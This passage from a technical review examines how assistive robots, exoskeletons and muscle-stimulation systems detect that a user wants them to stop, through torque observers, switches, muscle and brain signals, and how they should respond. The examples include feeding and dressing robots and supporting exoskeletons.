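- *g* is the torque needed to hold each joint up against gravity.
- *K* contains one positive number for each joint, called a gain, which sets how quickly the estimate responds.

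Without outside contact, the momentum should change at the rate τ + Cᵀq̇ − g. Adding this up over time gives the predicted momentum, and the gap between the actual and predicted momentum reveals the outside torque. The *r* inside the integral feeds the torque estimate back into the calculation, so during a steady push the estimate settles at the right value instead of growing forever.

The method uses momentum because acceleration is hard to measure well. Haddadin and colleagues explain that estimating acceleration from joint positions adds noise and delay.

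*SafePR* (2025), which applies the observer to robots with several legs driving one platform, gives an equation for how the estimate catches up with the real force. For one joint and a steady outside torque *T* that begins at time zero, the equation leads to:

r(t) = T(1 − e^(−Kt))

Suppose *K* is 25 per second and the machine stops when the estimate reaches 10 newton-metres. A push of 40 newton-metres triggers the stop after about 12 milliseconds, and a push of 12 newton-metres after about 72. A push of 9 newton-metres never triggers it. Even 72 milliseconds is short compared with the time a person needs to notice a problem and act, so for a frail user the threshold matters much more than the speed of the calculation.

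A higher gain makes the estimate respond faster but also lets through more noise. *Sensor less Collision Detection and Isolation*, a presentation from the German AI research centre DFKI, recommends setting the gain as high as the noise allows. *Fast Contact Detection via Fusion of Joint and Inertial Sensors* (2025) warns that a poorly chosen gain can, in extreme cases, make the robot detect contact that isn't there. Its method adds motion sensors to the usual joint sensors to make detection fast and robust.

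The observer can also detect a user who braces and holds still, without waiting 3 seconds. If a motor is applying 15 newton-metres more than it needs to hold up the arm, and the arm isn't moving, something outside must be pushing back with about 15 newton-metres. The stimulation suit can't easily use this method because it requires knowing *τ*, which in the suit's case is the torque produced by the user's own muscle. The torque from a given current depends on where the electrodes sit and how tired the muscle is.

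Errors in the model can look like pushes. If a robot picks up a half-kilogram cup 0.6 metres from its shoulder with its arm horizontal, and the model doesn't include the cup, the observer calculates about 3 newton-metres of outside torque. Errors in estimating friction have a similar effect. The threshold has to be higher than these errors, or the machine will keep stopping when nobody is pushing it.

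Some pushes produce no torque for the observer to detect. If the user pushes straight along the arm towards a joint, the force doesn't tend to turn that joint. Locating a contact is even harder than detecting it. *Contact Sensing via Joint Torque Sensors and a Force/Torque Sensor* (2025) gives the example of a two-jointed leg moving in a plane. The leg provides two torque measurements, but a contact has three unknowns (its position and the two components of its force). The paper adds a separate force sensor to supply the missing information.

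### Learning what a normal meal looks like

A robot can also learn from examples how its sensor readings normally change during a task. Park, Kim and colleagues (2016), in *Towards Assistive Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator*, used a PR2, a two-armed research robot on wheels, to feed yogurt to five non-disabled people. A statistical model learned the usual pattern of readings during scooping and feeding, and a classifier labelled a new attempt an anomaly when it differed too much from that pattern. The robot was designed to then halt or take corrective action, such as pulling back its arm after a sudden loud noise.

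The researchers asked each participant to cause ten anomalies on purpose by pushing the arm while it was scooping, making unexpected noises, or refusing to open their mouth when the spoon arrived. A closed mouth is a clear refusal, but it exerts no force until the spoon touches the lips, so a torque threshold can't detect it before then. A detector trained on normal bites might at least detect that the expected bite isn't happening.

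Park and colleagues' detector did better than earlier versions with fixed or changing thresholds when they plotted the share of anomalies each one caught against the share of normal attempts it wrongly flagged. However, they ran this comparison on recordings, including 53 normal and 39 abnormal feeding attempts, so it did not test whether a push stopped the arm in time. They also removed 14 unusual recordings by hand because these interfered with training, although a robot in someone's home would have to cope with unusual meals too.

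No disabled person had eaten with the system. Henry Evans, who has severe quadriplegia, had operated it over the internet to feed somebody else. He used a head tracker and a mouse button, which also let him use an on-screen stop command. Many people with quadriplegia could not push the arm away.

### Telling a refusal from an accident

After detecting a force, a machine may also assess whether the person applied it deliberately. DFKI suggests using the size of the force and how quickly it varies. A collision typically produces a short, sharp spike, whereas a deliberate push builds up and lasts longer. But a frightened person's sudden shove could look more like a collision than a calm push would.

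Telling deliberate contact from accidental contact matters more when the machine treats a deliberate push as an instruction to do something other than stop. In *Adaptive Motion Planning via Contact-Based Intent Inference for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), a person supervises a robot that is taking a computer apart. When the robot's camera can't see an obstacle, the person briefly pushes the arm, and the robot changes its path and continues towards its goal. In one trial, a deliberately strong push sent the path further than necessary, and a second push in the other direction helped bring it back. This works for steering a robot around an obstacle, but if a robot washing someone's arm responded the same way, a push meant to make it stop might only make it approach from a different angle.

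Researchers have also recently tried to identify what is touching the robot. *Multi-Class Human/Object Detection on Robot Manipulators using Proprioceptive Sensing* (2025) uses the robot's own joint sensors to distinguish between people, soft objects and hard objects. According to the paper, a robot that mistakes a person for an object may fail to take the necessary precautions. But a machine that is meant to touch someone must also detect whether that person wants the contact to continue.

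*Multimodal Interaction Estimation for Contact-Aware Adaptive Impedance Control* (2026) describes a controller that distinguishes an unknown load from a human push anywhere on the arm, then adjusts how much weight the arm supports and how easily it gives way. If a controller of this kind mistook a steady downward push for a heavy load, the arm would lift harder against the person trying to push it away, which could be worse than not detecting the push at all.

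A robot that stops can still trap the person, as HuggieBot would if it froze mid-hug. Haddadin and colleagues therefore recommend using the location, direction and strength of the contact force to choose a better response.

### Spasms, weak pushes and strong machines

Muscle spasms can resist a machine as strongly as a deliberate push. In people with spasticity, muscles tighten when something stretches them, and faster stretching usually makes them tighten more. An exoskeleton that bends a stiff knee can therefore cause the resistance it detects. The user didn't ask it to stop, but forcing the joint could injure them, so slowing or stopping may still be right. If the exoskeleton then resumes at the same speed, it may set off another spasm.

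Weak users' pushes may never reach the threshold for detecting resistance. A person whose legs are completely paralysed can't deliberately push back with them. If that person wears a leg exoskeleton, the forces it detects will come from spasms, obstacles, the ground and upper-body movements.

More sensitive sensors could help people who have some movement left. *Physiology-informed layered sensing for intelligent human-exoskeleton interaction* (Tang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a fabric ankle sleeve with stretch sensors. Seven healthy people walked in a light ankle exoskeleton that gave them small, unexpected pushes, and they pressed a handheld button when they felt unstable. A classifier using the skin-stretch data detected 96.4% of these events in people whose data it had not been trained on, mostly within 100 milliseconds of the push.

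The researchers argue that ordinary force thresholds can miss such small disturbances. But the sleeve detected when the machine had unsettled the wearer, which is not quite the same as detecting resistance. The 96.4% figure also doesn't show how often the sleeve would interrupt normal walking, and spasticity or an uneven gait could change the signals.

Whether someone can overpower muscle stimulation depends on the muscle and the strength of the current. In the *Affordance++* study, stimulation meant to open the hand sometimes failed to make people drop a cube. A healthy adult can probably overcome weak stimulation like this. Ho and colleagues' suit has a setting too weak to move the limb, a medium setting, and one at the highest intensity set during the user's calibration. Calibration is meant to make the movements painless, but the user may still be unable to reverse them. A stimulated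 grip may be especially hard to open, because the muscles that close the fingers are stronger than the ones that open them.

Exoskeletons vary even more. The pushes in Tang and colleagues' experiment were below 0.3 newton-metres per kilogram of body weight, or about 22 newton-metres for a 75-kilogram person, which a healthy ankle can resist. An exoskeleton that lifts someone out of a chair needs much stronger motors, and a wearer with weak legs is unlikely to overpower them. Such a machine needs to detect the wearer's effort before that effort produces visible movement. It can then stop assisting or switch to transparent mode, in which it follows the wearer with as little resistance as possible.

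### Pushing the machine or pressing a button

People can also use touch as a deliberate command, like pressing a button. *Tap and Push* (Gleeson, Currie and colleagues, 2015) compared taps and pushes in assembly tasks. The robots had no force sensors, so the software estimated contact from the controller's effort to hold the robot in position. A tap had to reach 1.5 newtons, and a push had to move the robot at least 20 millimetres.

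In the first experiment, 20 people used a small desktop robot to simulate tightening bolts in a mostly fixed order. Buttons were slightly better than touch, saving about 2 to 4 seconds in some versions of the task. The arm was soft and wobbled, and its sensor readings were noisy, so the software sometimes misidentified taps. Nearly half the participants commented on difficulties with touch, and some didn't tap the robot hard enough because they were afraid of damaging it.

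In the second experiment, 23 people used a larger, stiffer robot arm. Touch was about 10% faster than buttons when the order of the bolts varied, and about 80% faster when people had to guide the arm into a cup. In the guiding task, 57% strongly preferred touch and nobody strongly preferred buttons. Touch had an obvious advantage there because people could move the arm directly, while the buttons moved it 3 millimetres at a time.

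Stopping an arm is much simpler than guiding it into a cup, so the first experiment, in which buttons did slightly better, may be the closer comparison. Touch commands can also be ambiguous. A downward tap on the small robot paused its arm if it was moving, but sent it down to the bolt if it was waiting. Someone who tapped just as the arm came to rest could have started it again. A machine that touches people would be safer if a push could stop a movement but never start one.

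## What can users press, squeeze or signal instead?

Someone who can't speak clearly or push hard may still be able to press a button, change their grip, click a mouse or tense a muscle. For people who can do none of these, researchers are trying to detect the wish to stop from brain signals.

These controls either stop the machine when the user acts, as an emergency stop button does, or let it move only while the user holds a switch. If the user faints and lets go of the switch, the machine stops, but a machine with only a stop button keeps moving.

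### Reaching a button

An emergency stop is usually a red button on its own circuit. Pressing it typically cuts off the motors without going through the main software, so it works even if a program has crashed or a language model has misunderstood the user. Using the button takes almost no skill, but the user has to be able to reach it.

*Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (Park, Hoshi and colleagues, 2019) describes a later version of the PR2 feeding robot, which uses a camera to find the user's mouth and puts the spoon inside. The PR2 has a run-stop button that cuts power to its motors, and springs keep its arms from dropping quickly when the power goes off. During the tests, an experimenter always had a run-stop button ready.

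The designers also gave users their own stop button on a tablet. Users start each step by tapping an on-screen button, such as "Feeding". While the robot is moving, a stop button fills the browser window, so users can tap anywhere in it to stop the robot. The browser then sends a stop command to the robot's control program, which ends the movement and returns the arm to where that step began.

This button is easier to hit than a physical one, but it depends on the browser, the network and the control program. In the first author's long-term trial, 16 of 444 feeds failed, and the causes included a system freeze. A freeze in the control program could disable the on-screen button, but the run-stop would still cut the power.

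Eight people with motor impairments, aged 23 to 72, then used the tablet to feed themselves yogurt and fruit. The robot succeeded in 99 of 100 attempts, and the only failure occurred when someone accidentally tapped the stop button. Some participants tapped the screen several times because it gave no feedback. If the first tap started the robot, the next could land on the stop button that had just appeared, although it is unclear from the paper whether this caused the accidental stop. Ignoring taps for the first half-second after the button appears would prevent such mistakes, but the user would be unable to stop the robot during that time.

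No single type of control suited everyone. One participant with numb fingers preferred physical buttons, while another with weak hands found the touchscreen easier.

Like the earlier version, this one had an anomaly detector that could stop the robot without the user's help. For the test with disabled participants, the researchers made the detector less sensitive to avoid false alarms. They explain that they weren't studying the detector and that an experimenter was ready to stop the robot. They had also turned off the arm controller's response to a touch-sensitive sleeve so that false contact readings couldn't alter the movement.

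These were reasonable choices for a supervised study. But someone eating alone would have no experimenter to rely on, and would probably need a more sensitive detector, which would interrupt more meals. The 99% success rate doesn't show how well the robot would work at that sensitivity.

### Opening or closing a hand

Users don't have to reach for a three-position enabling switch, because they are already holding it. Factory workers hold one while they stand near a robot to teach it new movements. The switch is on only while the user presses it lightly, and it turns off if they let go or squeeze hard, according to *What is a 3-position enabling switch?*, a guide from the Japanese switch manufacturer IDEC. Turning it on doesn't start the robot, but allows other controls to do so.

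An ordinary two-position switch would stop the robot if a startled worker let go, but keep it running if they squeezed harder. IDEC argues that nobody can predict which the worker will do, so a three-position switch stops the machine either way. After a hard squeeze, the switch stays off until the user releases it completely. Kamatani, Watanabe and colleagues point out in *Development of Universal Three-position Enabling Switches to Achieve High Level of Safety* that the robot could otherwise restart when the worker took a breath and loosened their grip.

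The switch also has to work when part of it breaks. Electrical contacts can weld together, which would leave the robot running after the worker let go. An IDEC manual on the website ManualsLib describes two sets of contacts, either of which can stop the machine. If one set opens and the other stays closed, a safety relay prevents a restart.

Manufacturers base the design on tests of startled people, but those tests are hard to find. IDEC's catalogue page, *Enabling Switches*, refers only to "human behavioral studies". The manual quotes a note in the American robot safety standard ANSI/RIA R15.06, which says tests have shown that people in an emergency may "release an object, or hold on tighter". *Development and its application of Three-Position Enabling Switch considering Safety in Ergonomics*, by Miyauchi, Fukui and colleagues, cites the same note and checks by Japan's Research Institute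 of Industrial Safety, but gives no figures. A document from Japan's health and labour ministry (MHLW) lists two 2019 conference posters evaluating the switches' effectiveness, so more recent data may exist.

Without the original results, it is unclear how many people let go, squeezed, or did neither. The last group matters most, because the machine keeps running if someone freezes without changing their grip.

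The user's grip strength also matters. Kamatani and colleagues compare three hand-held IDEC switches that let the machine run at a moderate grip and stop it when the user lets go or squeezes harder. The stiffest takes about 12 newtons to keep the machine running and about 46 to stop it, while the lightest takes about 3 and 27. A frightened user who can manage only 20 newtons couldn't stop the machine by clenching, even with the lightest switch, and would have to let go.

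Reducing the force needed to squeeze the switch off would cause more accidental stops, because workers may hold it for hours and tighten their grip without noticing. When 42 people ranked the three switches, those with longer hands were more likely to prefer the one that took the most extra force to squeeze off. The survey covered only preferences, so it doesn't show which switch people would operate correctly when startled.

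An enabling switch, which allows movement only while the user holds it in its middle position, might suit someone wearing a leg exoskeleton, though a hand spasm could stop the exoskeleton mid-step. If electrical stimulation is closing the hand that holds the switch, the current could keep the switch in that position after the user tries to let go.

*Analysis of human grip strength in physical Human Robot Interaction* (Tran, Liu and colleagues, 2015) provides separate evidence about clenching. In a simulation of grit blasting, people held the handle of an arm exoskeleton and kept a laser dot on a path. One sensor measured how tightly they gripped the handle, and another measured how hard they pushed it. When the exoskeleton suddenly pulled away from the path, their grip tightened about 0.2 seconds before they pushed back. When they chose to change path, they pushed about 0.3 seconds before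 their grip changed.

A grip sensor might therefore detect a problem before a push sensor. The order of the two signals might also help a machine tell a startled user from one steering it on purpose. But Tran and colleagues measured grip without using it to stop the exoskeleton, and they don't say how many people took part. The experiment supports the claim that surprised people clench, but it can't show how often they would let go, because participants had to keep the dot on the path and so had a reason to hold on.

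### Kicking, tapping and screaming

Other instinctive reactions could serve as stop signals. In *Fight-or-Flight*, Mahadevan, Somanath and Sharlin (2018) asked five designers how they would respond to robots that were about to hurt them, and how the robots could detect that response. The designers suggested kicking a robot vacuum cleaner, tapping a small humanoid robot and screaming at a large one. They rejected touching a self-driving car because of its size and speed, and suggested gestures or changes in posture instead.

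With this approach, a frightened person wouldn't have to remember a command or find a button. The researchers also hoped the robot could correct its behaviour and carry on, instead of shutting down as it would with an industrial "kill switch". But this was a design exercise in which nobody built a detector or faced a real threat. Mahadevan and colleagues say they would first need to check that people actually behave this way around robots.

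Many people who need a robot to feed or scratch them couldn't stop it with a kick, but some could scream. A scream detector might work for someone whose speech is too slurred for a speech recogniser to understand "stop". It would have to ignore laughter, the television and other people's voices.

### Moving the head or eyes

Henry Evans, who helped develop the PR2 feeding system, can't speak, so he can't use voice commands. Over three days at home, he made more than 130 attempts to feed himself with the system, using his head tracker and mouse button.

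Each feed took him about 78 seconds, twice as long as for non-disabled participants. Park and colleagues attribute this to the time he needed to point the cursor and his more frequent use of the spoon-wiping function. Wiping took about 17 seconds and he used it in 85% of feeds, so it would explain only about 14 of the extra 39 seconds.

A slow pointer is tolerable for requesting another spoonful but not for an emergency. The stop button fills the screen, so Evans can click it without aiming as long as the cursor is over the browser window. This lets him keep his head still while the spoon is in his mouth.

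A stop button that fills the whole screen could be a nuisance with an eye tracker. Without a way to click, people often select things by looking at them for a set time, so just watching the screen could stop the robot. An eye-controlled stop would need a smaller target or a distinctive eye movement, and either would take more effort to use.

Stopping the robot may not make the user safe. Evans has difficulty swallowing, and stopping the spoon wouldn't help him if he choked. Park and colleagues suggest that robots for such users may need an alarm to call a caregiver.

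### Tensing a muscle

Users can't move their heads freely while controlling a device with a head tracker, and a control held in the mouth gets in the way of eating. The system in *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (Yang, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) uses signals from the forearms instead. After a spinal cord injury, a person may be unable to move their hand visibly but still produce faint electrical signals in the muscles that control it. Fabric sleeves with 128 electrodes on each arm pick up these signals, and a neural network identifies the gesture the person is attempting. The gestures control Stretch, a light robot with wheels and one arm.

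Two men with quadriplegia tested the gesture recognition. One of them, aged 39, had the robot at home for 12 days and used it to drink from a cup, scratch his shoulder and wipe his face. In the last seven days, the system averaged 90.9% accuracy on his left hand and 98.0% on his right. It distinguished five states, including rest, on the left hand but only three on the right, because accuracy there had averaged 76.6% with five.

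The system makes a prediction about every 40 milliseconds. It acts on a gesture only if at least 6 of the last 11 predictions agree, which takes 240 to 440 milliseconds. This rule and smoothing together cut the rate of false activations from 8.3% to 0.5% on the right hand and from 4.2% to 0.1% on the left.

The robot moves while the user holds a gesture, and the system treats uncertain signals as rest. The user can therefore stop the robot by relaxing, and no gesture is reserved for stopping. When the robot drives itself to another room, it also advances along its route only while the user keeps signalling. A signal to go backwards overrides the route completely.

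Relaxing should take about 240 milliseconds to register, because it takes six new predictions of rest to outvote the old gesture. Signal processing and the robot's braking would add to that delay, and Yang and colleagues did not measure the total.

This arrangement resembles an enabling switch, but it lacks the position that stops the machine when the user squeezes hard. If a frightened user tensed up, or a spasm produced a signal like one of the gestures, the robot could keep moving. The user can also turn off gesture control by voice, but that depends on the Whisper speech recogniser.

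The robot also has motor current limits that stop a joint when it meets too much resistance, and a run-stop button on its head that stops the motors. The button is meant for a researcher or caregiver to press, and a researcher stayed nearby during the study.

A control error once brought the robot's arm and wrist into contact with the user's torso. He wasn't hurt, and Yang and colleagues cite this as an example of how cautious the current limits are, but one harmless contact is weak evidence of safety. The robot's obstacle sensor slowed its wheels as it approached something, but nothing similar protected the user from its arm. His existing injury had taken away much of the feeling in his body, so he might not notice an unwanted touch unless he saw it.

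Muscle signals worked well enough for this man to control a robot every day, and relaxing gave him a practical way to stop it. But they couldn't replace the run-stop button, because an emergency stop has to work even when the user hasn't slept. One day, after going without sleep, he appeared to miss several prompts to make a gesture. The researchers also had to retrain the system about twice a day, usually because a sleeve had shifted.

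### Imagining a movement

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Rhythms over the brain's movement areas change when people imagine moving an arm, and change again when they imagine stopping. In two studies led by Kanishka Mitra, researchers tried to use the second change to stop Harmony, an exoskeleton that moves the wearer's arms.

*Characterizing the onset and offset of motor imagery during passive arm movements* (Mitra, Racz and colleagues, 2026) describes a study, first presented at a 2023 conference, that recorded ten healthy young adults. Coloured lights signalled when to imagine moving their right arm and when to imagine stopping. An exoskeleton moved the arm on a fixed schedule, whatever they imagined. Software then sorted one-second stretches of the recordings by whether people were continuing to imagine movement or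 ending it.

It was right 66.6% of the time on average. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time, and the researchers calculated that a score above 54.4% was unlikely to be luck. The recordings therefore contain some information about stopping, but far too little for a dependable control. Suppose a detector made one independent decision a second and wrongly stopped the arm in a third of them. The chance of completing a five-second reach without a false stop would be:

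(2/3)⁵ ≈ 0.13, or 13%

Some of the 66.6% accuracy may also come from the exoskeleton rather than the brain, because the exoskeleton was slowing down towards the end of the period in which people imagined stopping. Accuracy was only about 57% at the start of that period. The researchers think the slowing had little effect and that accuracy started low because people needed time to react to the light.

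In the later study, Mitra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Decoding of Movement Onset and Offset for Brain-Controlled Rehabilitation Exoskeleton*, connected the decoder to the exoskeleton. Eight healthy adults started a reach by imagining movement, then tried to stop the arm near a target by imagining a halt. The stop command removed only one part of the motor torque:

total torque = support for the robot's weight and motion + shoulder coordination + *g* × assistance

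The value of *g* is 1 while the exoskeleton is assisting and 0 after a stop. Setting it to 0 ends the reach but keeps the other two terms, so the arm stays up.

The decoder issued a stop in 64.5% of reaches. In about 21% it made no decision in time, and in most of the rest it classified the person as still imagining movement. After a missed stop, the exoskeleton carried the person's arm into a foam target.

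On average, successful stops came 3.3 to 3.4 seconds after the arm began to move. Participants were supposed to wait until their hand was near the target, and the experiment didn't record when they decided to stop, so the stopping latency is unknown. The decoder adds some delay because it analyses the last second of brain activity, smooths the result, and acts only after the signal has stayed above a threshold for a quarter of a second.

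Even 64.5% may be too high. Mitra and colleagues counted a hit whenever the decoder signalled a stop within the time limit, and they had no independent sign of when the participant began to imagine stopping. A false alarm halfway through a reach could therefore count as a hit. They leave a fuller study of false activations to future work.

They also found a fault in their decoder that may be fixable. Brain signals drift over time, and the decoder corrected for this using moments when people were trying to start or stop. This made the signals for starting and stopping harder to distinguish from other signals. When the team used the rest period before each trial instead, the decoder's score for telling stopping from continuing rose from 0.62 to 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The team got this result by reanalysing the recordings and had not yet tested the new method with people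 controlling the exoskeleton.

A decoder that misses about a third of attempts by calm, healthy young adults can't serve as a safety stop. It may do worse with stroke patients, whose brain rhythms vary more and who may tire. It could be useful for ordinary control, such as ending a therapy exercise near a target, where a miss does little harm.

The decoder might also back up another control. If a switch missed 5% of attempts and the decoder independently missed 35.5%, both would fail about 1.8% of the time. But the decoder would add its own false alarms, and fear might disrupt both signals at once.

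Requiring the user to keep imagining the movement would make some failures safer, because losing the signal would stop the machine. Other researchers have tried this, but Mitra and colleagues note that the method becomes unreliable once the robot moves, because sensations from the arm and interference from the machine mask the signal. The arm could then stop repeatedly when the user wanted it to continue. For now, someone who can only imagine a movement needs another person nearby to press a stop button.

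## What should the machine do once it has been told to stop?

A machine that touches its user can be dangerous even after it obeys a stop command. Examples include an exoskeleton that goes slack, a hugging robot that freezes, and a stimulated hand that drops a cup of hot tea. A fork that freezes in someone's mouth can also injure them if their head jerks forward.

The designer has to choose a response that suits the machine and the situation. The machine could cut its power, brake and then cut its power, hold its position under power, go limp, back away, or slow down.

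### The three stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops by what happens to the motors' power. The equipment maker Schneider Electric summarises the three categories:

- **Category 0:** the machine cuts power to the motors immediately.
- **Category 1:** the motors use power to brake, and the machine cuts the power once they have stopped.
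- **Category 2:** the motors use power to brake, and the power stays on afterwards.

A category 0 stop gives the least control over how the machine comes to rest, even though it sounds the safest. Universal Robots' *Glossary* explains that in a category 0 stop each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm can leave its planned path. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on the path. This difference could matter a great deal when the arm is holding a fork near someone's eyes.

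The categories describe the motors' power, which doesn't settle what the user will feel. Cutting the power makes an arm with automatic brakes go rigid, but it makes a stimulated muscle relax. Three of the six responses aren't stop categories at all:

| Response | Stop category | Effect on someone touching the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Cut power | 0 | The joints lock if they have brakes, and otherwise go slack |
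| Brake, then cut power | 1 | The machine slows under control, then locks or goes slack |
| Hold position under power | 2 | The machine stays put and pushes back if the person tries to move it |
| Go limp | None | The machine follows the person's movements |
| Back away | None | The machine moves off the person or opens its grip |
| Slow down | None | The contact continues |

According to a manual from the motor manufacturer JVL, the standard requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or 1. Both categories end with the power off, so a machine that needs power to keep its user safe also needs another kind of stop.

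### A fork in the mouth

Some people can't lean forward to take food from a fork, so a robot feeding them has to place the food inside their mouth. *Feel the Bite* (Jenamani, Stabile and colleagues, 2024) describes an arm that does this for people who may also have muscle spasms. The arm copies how a careful human would respond to a spasm. If the person's head jerks forward before the fork goes in, the arm pulls back. If the fork is already inside, the arm goes limp so that the fork moves with the head.

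The feeding robot uses force readings and camera images from the first 100 milliseconds of contact to distinguish an accidental bump, a tongue steering the fork, a spasm and a bite. It gives way to a tongue or a spasm, and withdraws after a bite.

Jenamani and colleagues compared different robot responses by testing them on 14 non-disabled people, who sat strapped into a wheelchair and imitated spasms after coaching from an occupational therapist. When the robot kept moving towards its target during a spasm, the peak force was significantly higher than when it gave way, and participants found this uncomfortable. Another version withdrew at any contact, and participants ranked it the least satisfying.

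In this comparison, the researchers told the robot what kind of contact it was experiencing, so the results show which response works best when the robot identifies the contact correctly. When they later ran the classifier on data from the same study, it scored 0.72 on a measure that combines misses and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. Training it on each person's own data raised the score to 0.77. If it classified a spasm as a bite, the arm would try to pull the fork out while the person's head was jerking.

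Thirteen people who need help with eating used the full robotic feeding system and generally rated it safe and comfortable. The study didn't test what happened when someone asked the robot to stop. If the fork is in the person's mouth, the safest response is probably for the robot to go limp first, then withdraw the fork slowly once the mouth is open.

A robot with a force limit still needs to go limp when it stops. The feeding robot in *In-Mouth Robotic Bite Transfer with Visual and Haptic Sensing* (2022) stops moving if the force on the utensil exceeds 3 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 grams. This keeps the robot from pushing harder, but if the arm stays stiff, the user can still drive the force well past the limit by jerking their head forward.

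Going limp and withdrawing both require working motors and software. *An Adaptable, Safe, and Portable Robot-Assisted Feeding System* (Gordon, Jenamani and colleagues, 2024) describes a backup for when these fail. The user has a stop button near their head that shuts down the arm's controllers, and an experimenter has a switch that cuts the power. Neither pulls the fork out, so the fork's holder is designed to break at a weak point if the force gets too high, leaving only a soft silicone tip in the mouth. Gordon and colleagues report that it has never had to break during feeding inside the mouth.

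### An exoskeleton supporting its wearer

Going limp is the worst response for an exoskeleton holding up someone whose legs can't bear their weight. Locking every joint is better if both feet are on the ground and the wearer is balanced, but locking them mid-step could make the wearer topple over. A self-balancing exoskeleton such as Eve also needs its motors running to stay upright.

The safer response is to complete or reverse the step, reach a stable stance and hold it under power, as in a category 2 stop. The wearer can then sit down with help. Locking the knees is a reasonable fallback if the power fails.

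An exoskeleton that supports only an arm can go limp more safely. *A Semantic-Aware Framework for Safe and Intent-Integrative Assistance in Upper-Limb Exoskeletons* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes one that helps people carry objects. GPT-4o sets how fast and how firmly the exoskeleton should help, based on a description of the task, while a detector checks for signs of conflict between the machine and its wearer.

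The detector learned what normal movement looks like from recordings of two healthy men. It adds noise to the latest readings of position, speed and torque, then tries to reconstruct the originals. It does this badly when the readings are unlike the ones it learned from, which raises the anomaly score:

s = ‖x − x̂‖²

Here *x* is the set of actual readings and *x̂* is the reconstruction. When the score passes 0.5, the exoskeleton switches to transparent mode and GPT-4o makes a new plan. In this mode, the motors stay on to cancel the exoskeleton's own weight and friction, so the wearer feels less than 0.7 newton-metres of resistance when moving slowly.

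To test this, a wearer dropped a water bottle while the exoskeleton was helping to carry it. The score rose, the exoskeleton switched to transparent mode, and the wearer picked the bottle back up. Chen and colleagues don't report how many times they tried this or how long the switch took, and they didn't test a wearer who wanted the machine to stop.

A dropped bottle is an easy case because the wearer no longer has anything to hold up. When people lifted a dumbbell, the exoskeleton supplied an average of about 4.5 newton-metres at the shoulder and 3 at the elbow. If the exoskeleton stopped assisting while the wearer was still holding the dumbbell, the wearer would suddenly have to supply that torque.

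Chen and colleagues count it as an error if GPT-4o's plan switches off the support after the wearer handles a heavy or hazardous object and still needs the support. But the anomaly rule, as published, makes no exception for such objects. Reducing the support gradually would give the wearer time to take the weight.

### An arm around the body

HuggieBot opens its arms when it detects that the user wants to leave, and it should do the same after a spoken "stop". If its arms went limp instead, someone strong enough could push them apart, but a frail person might remain stuck under the weight of the arms.

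Experiments on a different kind of robot support moving away over going limp. *Safe Collision and Clamping Reaction for Parallel Robots During Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) compares responses in a robot with several jointed legs that move one platform. After the platform hit a fixed obstacle, backing away ended the contact, but going limp did not. Backing away alone ended it faster than backing away while also opening the robot's legs.

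But a robot can't back away from someone it surrounds. *SafePR* describes a later controller that backs away from a collision but opens the leg if it has clamped something. Opening is closer to ending a hug, although a hugging robot should open gradually if the person is leaning on it.

Straps can also attach a person to a robot arm. NimbRo, a two-armed robot on wheels from the University of Bonn, lets a person see, touch and move things in another place. The operator wears a virtual reality headset, and straps hold their hands in exoskeleton gloves mounted on a second pair of robot arms. These arms follow the operator's movements and push back when the distant robot touches something.

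Lenz, Schwarz and colleagues (2023), in *NimbRo wins ANA Avatar XPRIZE Immersive Telepresence Competition*, describe two levels of stop on each side. For the operator, they work like this:

- The software stop makes the arms hold their position under power. Helpers can then press a button on an arm and move it by hand.
- The hardware stop cuts the power, and mechanical brakes lock every joint.

The software stop resembles category 2, and the hardware stop resembles category 0. The software stop is usually better for an operator who is strapped in, because a helper can then move the arms to a comfortable position. The hardware stop is essential if the software fails, but it leaves the operator attached to rigid arms until somebody undoes the straps.

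The distant robot's software stop also holds its arms still, and it cuts power to the wheels so that people can push the robot away. Its hardware stop disconnects the battery and shuts down everything, including the control computer.

More than 150 people have operated NimbRo, including 35 in a user study. Trainers sometimes let new operators make the robot press its own emergency stop for fun. But Lenz and colleagues do not report how quickly either stop works or how long it takes to free an operator.

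### A stimulated hand holding something hot or heavy

Cutting the current to a stimulated hand is a category 0 stop with no brakes. That is probably right if the user is holding a hot pan handle and needs to let go quickly. But dropping a cup of hot tea could scald them, and dropping a heavy pot could injure their feet.

The right response also depends on the user's strength. Someone with a healthy hand can take over the grip when the current stops, especially if it fades over a second or so. A person with a paralysed hand can't, so the system should lower the object onto a surface before releasing it, unless the object is burning them.

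A single "stop" command doesn't indicate whether the user wants to hold the object or let go. Separate commands for "hold" and "let go" would help, but a person in pain may not choose carefully. The system could instead set a default response before the hand closes, based on what the object is. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 195 household items, and it identified all the dangerous ones when prompted to reason step by step. This suggests a language model could help set the default, although the test didn't involve anyone holding an object with a stimulated hand.

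### Slowing down

When somebody finds a movement uncomfortable but still wants the task done, slowing down may be enough. Rafiq, James and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing*, describe an arm that pulls a jacket sleeve over the user's left arm. Users type messages to a chatbot. If they report pain, the following happens:

1. The robot pauses and asks whether to continue more gently or abort.
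2. If the user chooses to continue, it moves more slowly.
3. It then asks whether the new speed is better, and slows further if the user wants.
4. If the user asks for a further reduction when the robot is already at its minimum speed, it aborts the task.

Users can also skip these steps by typing "Stop the dressing", which is one of the chatbot's example phrases for aborting.

Rafiq and colleagues tested the pain response in three trials with two healthy members of their research group. Two trials ended in an abort at the elbow. In the third, the user asked for two speed reductions and the robot finished dressing the arm. The trials show that the sequence can run as designed, but not that it relieves pain.

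In the trial described most fully, the force stayed steady while the speed fell, so a sleeve that moves more slowly can pull just as hard for longer. Slowing down may help with spasticity, but a tight sleeve or a twisted shoulder needs a different response.

The robot handles snagged clothing better because it responds to the force itself. Above 35 newtons, it pauses and then goes limp so the user can free the fabric. In one logged snag, it paused about 5 milliseconds after the force crossed the limit and went limp about 0.4 seconds later. The force had fallen below 2 newtons by the time dressing resumed. Across 12 trials, users fixed 25 of 31 serious snags this way and aborted the task in the other six.

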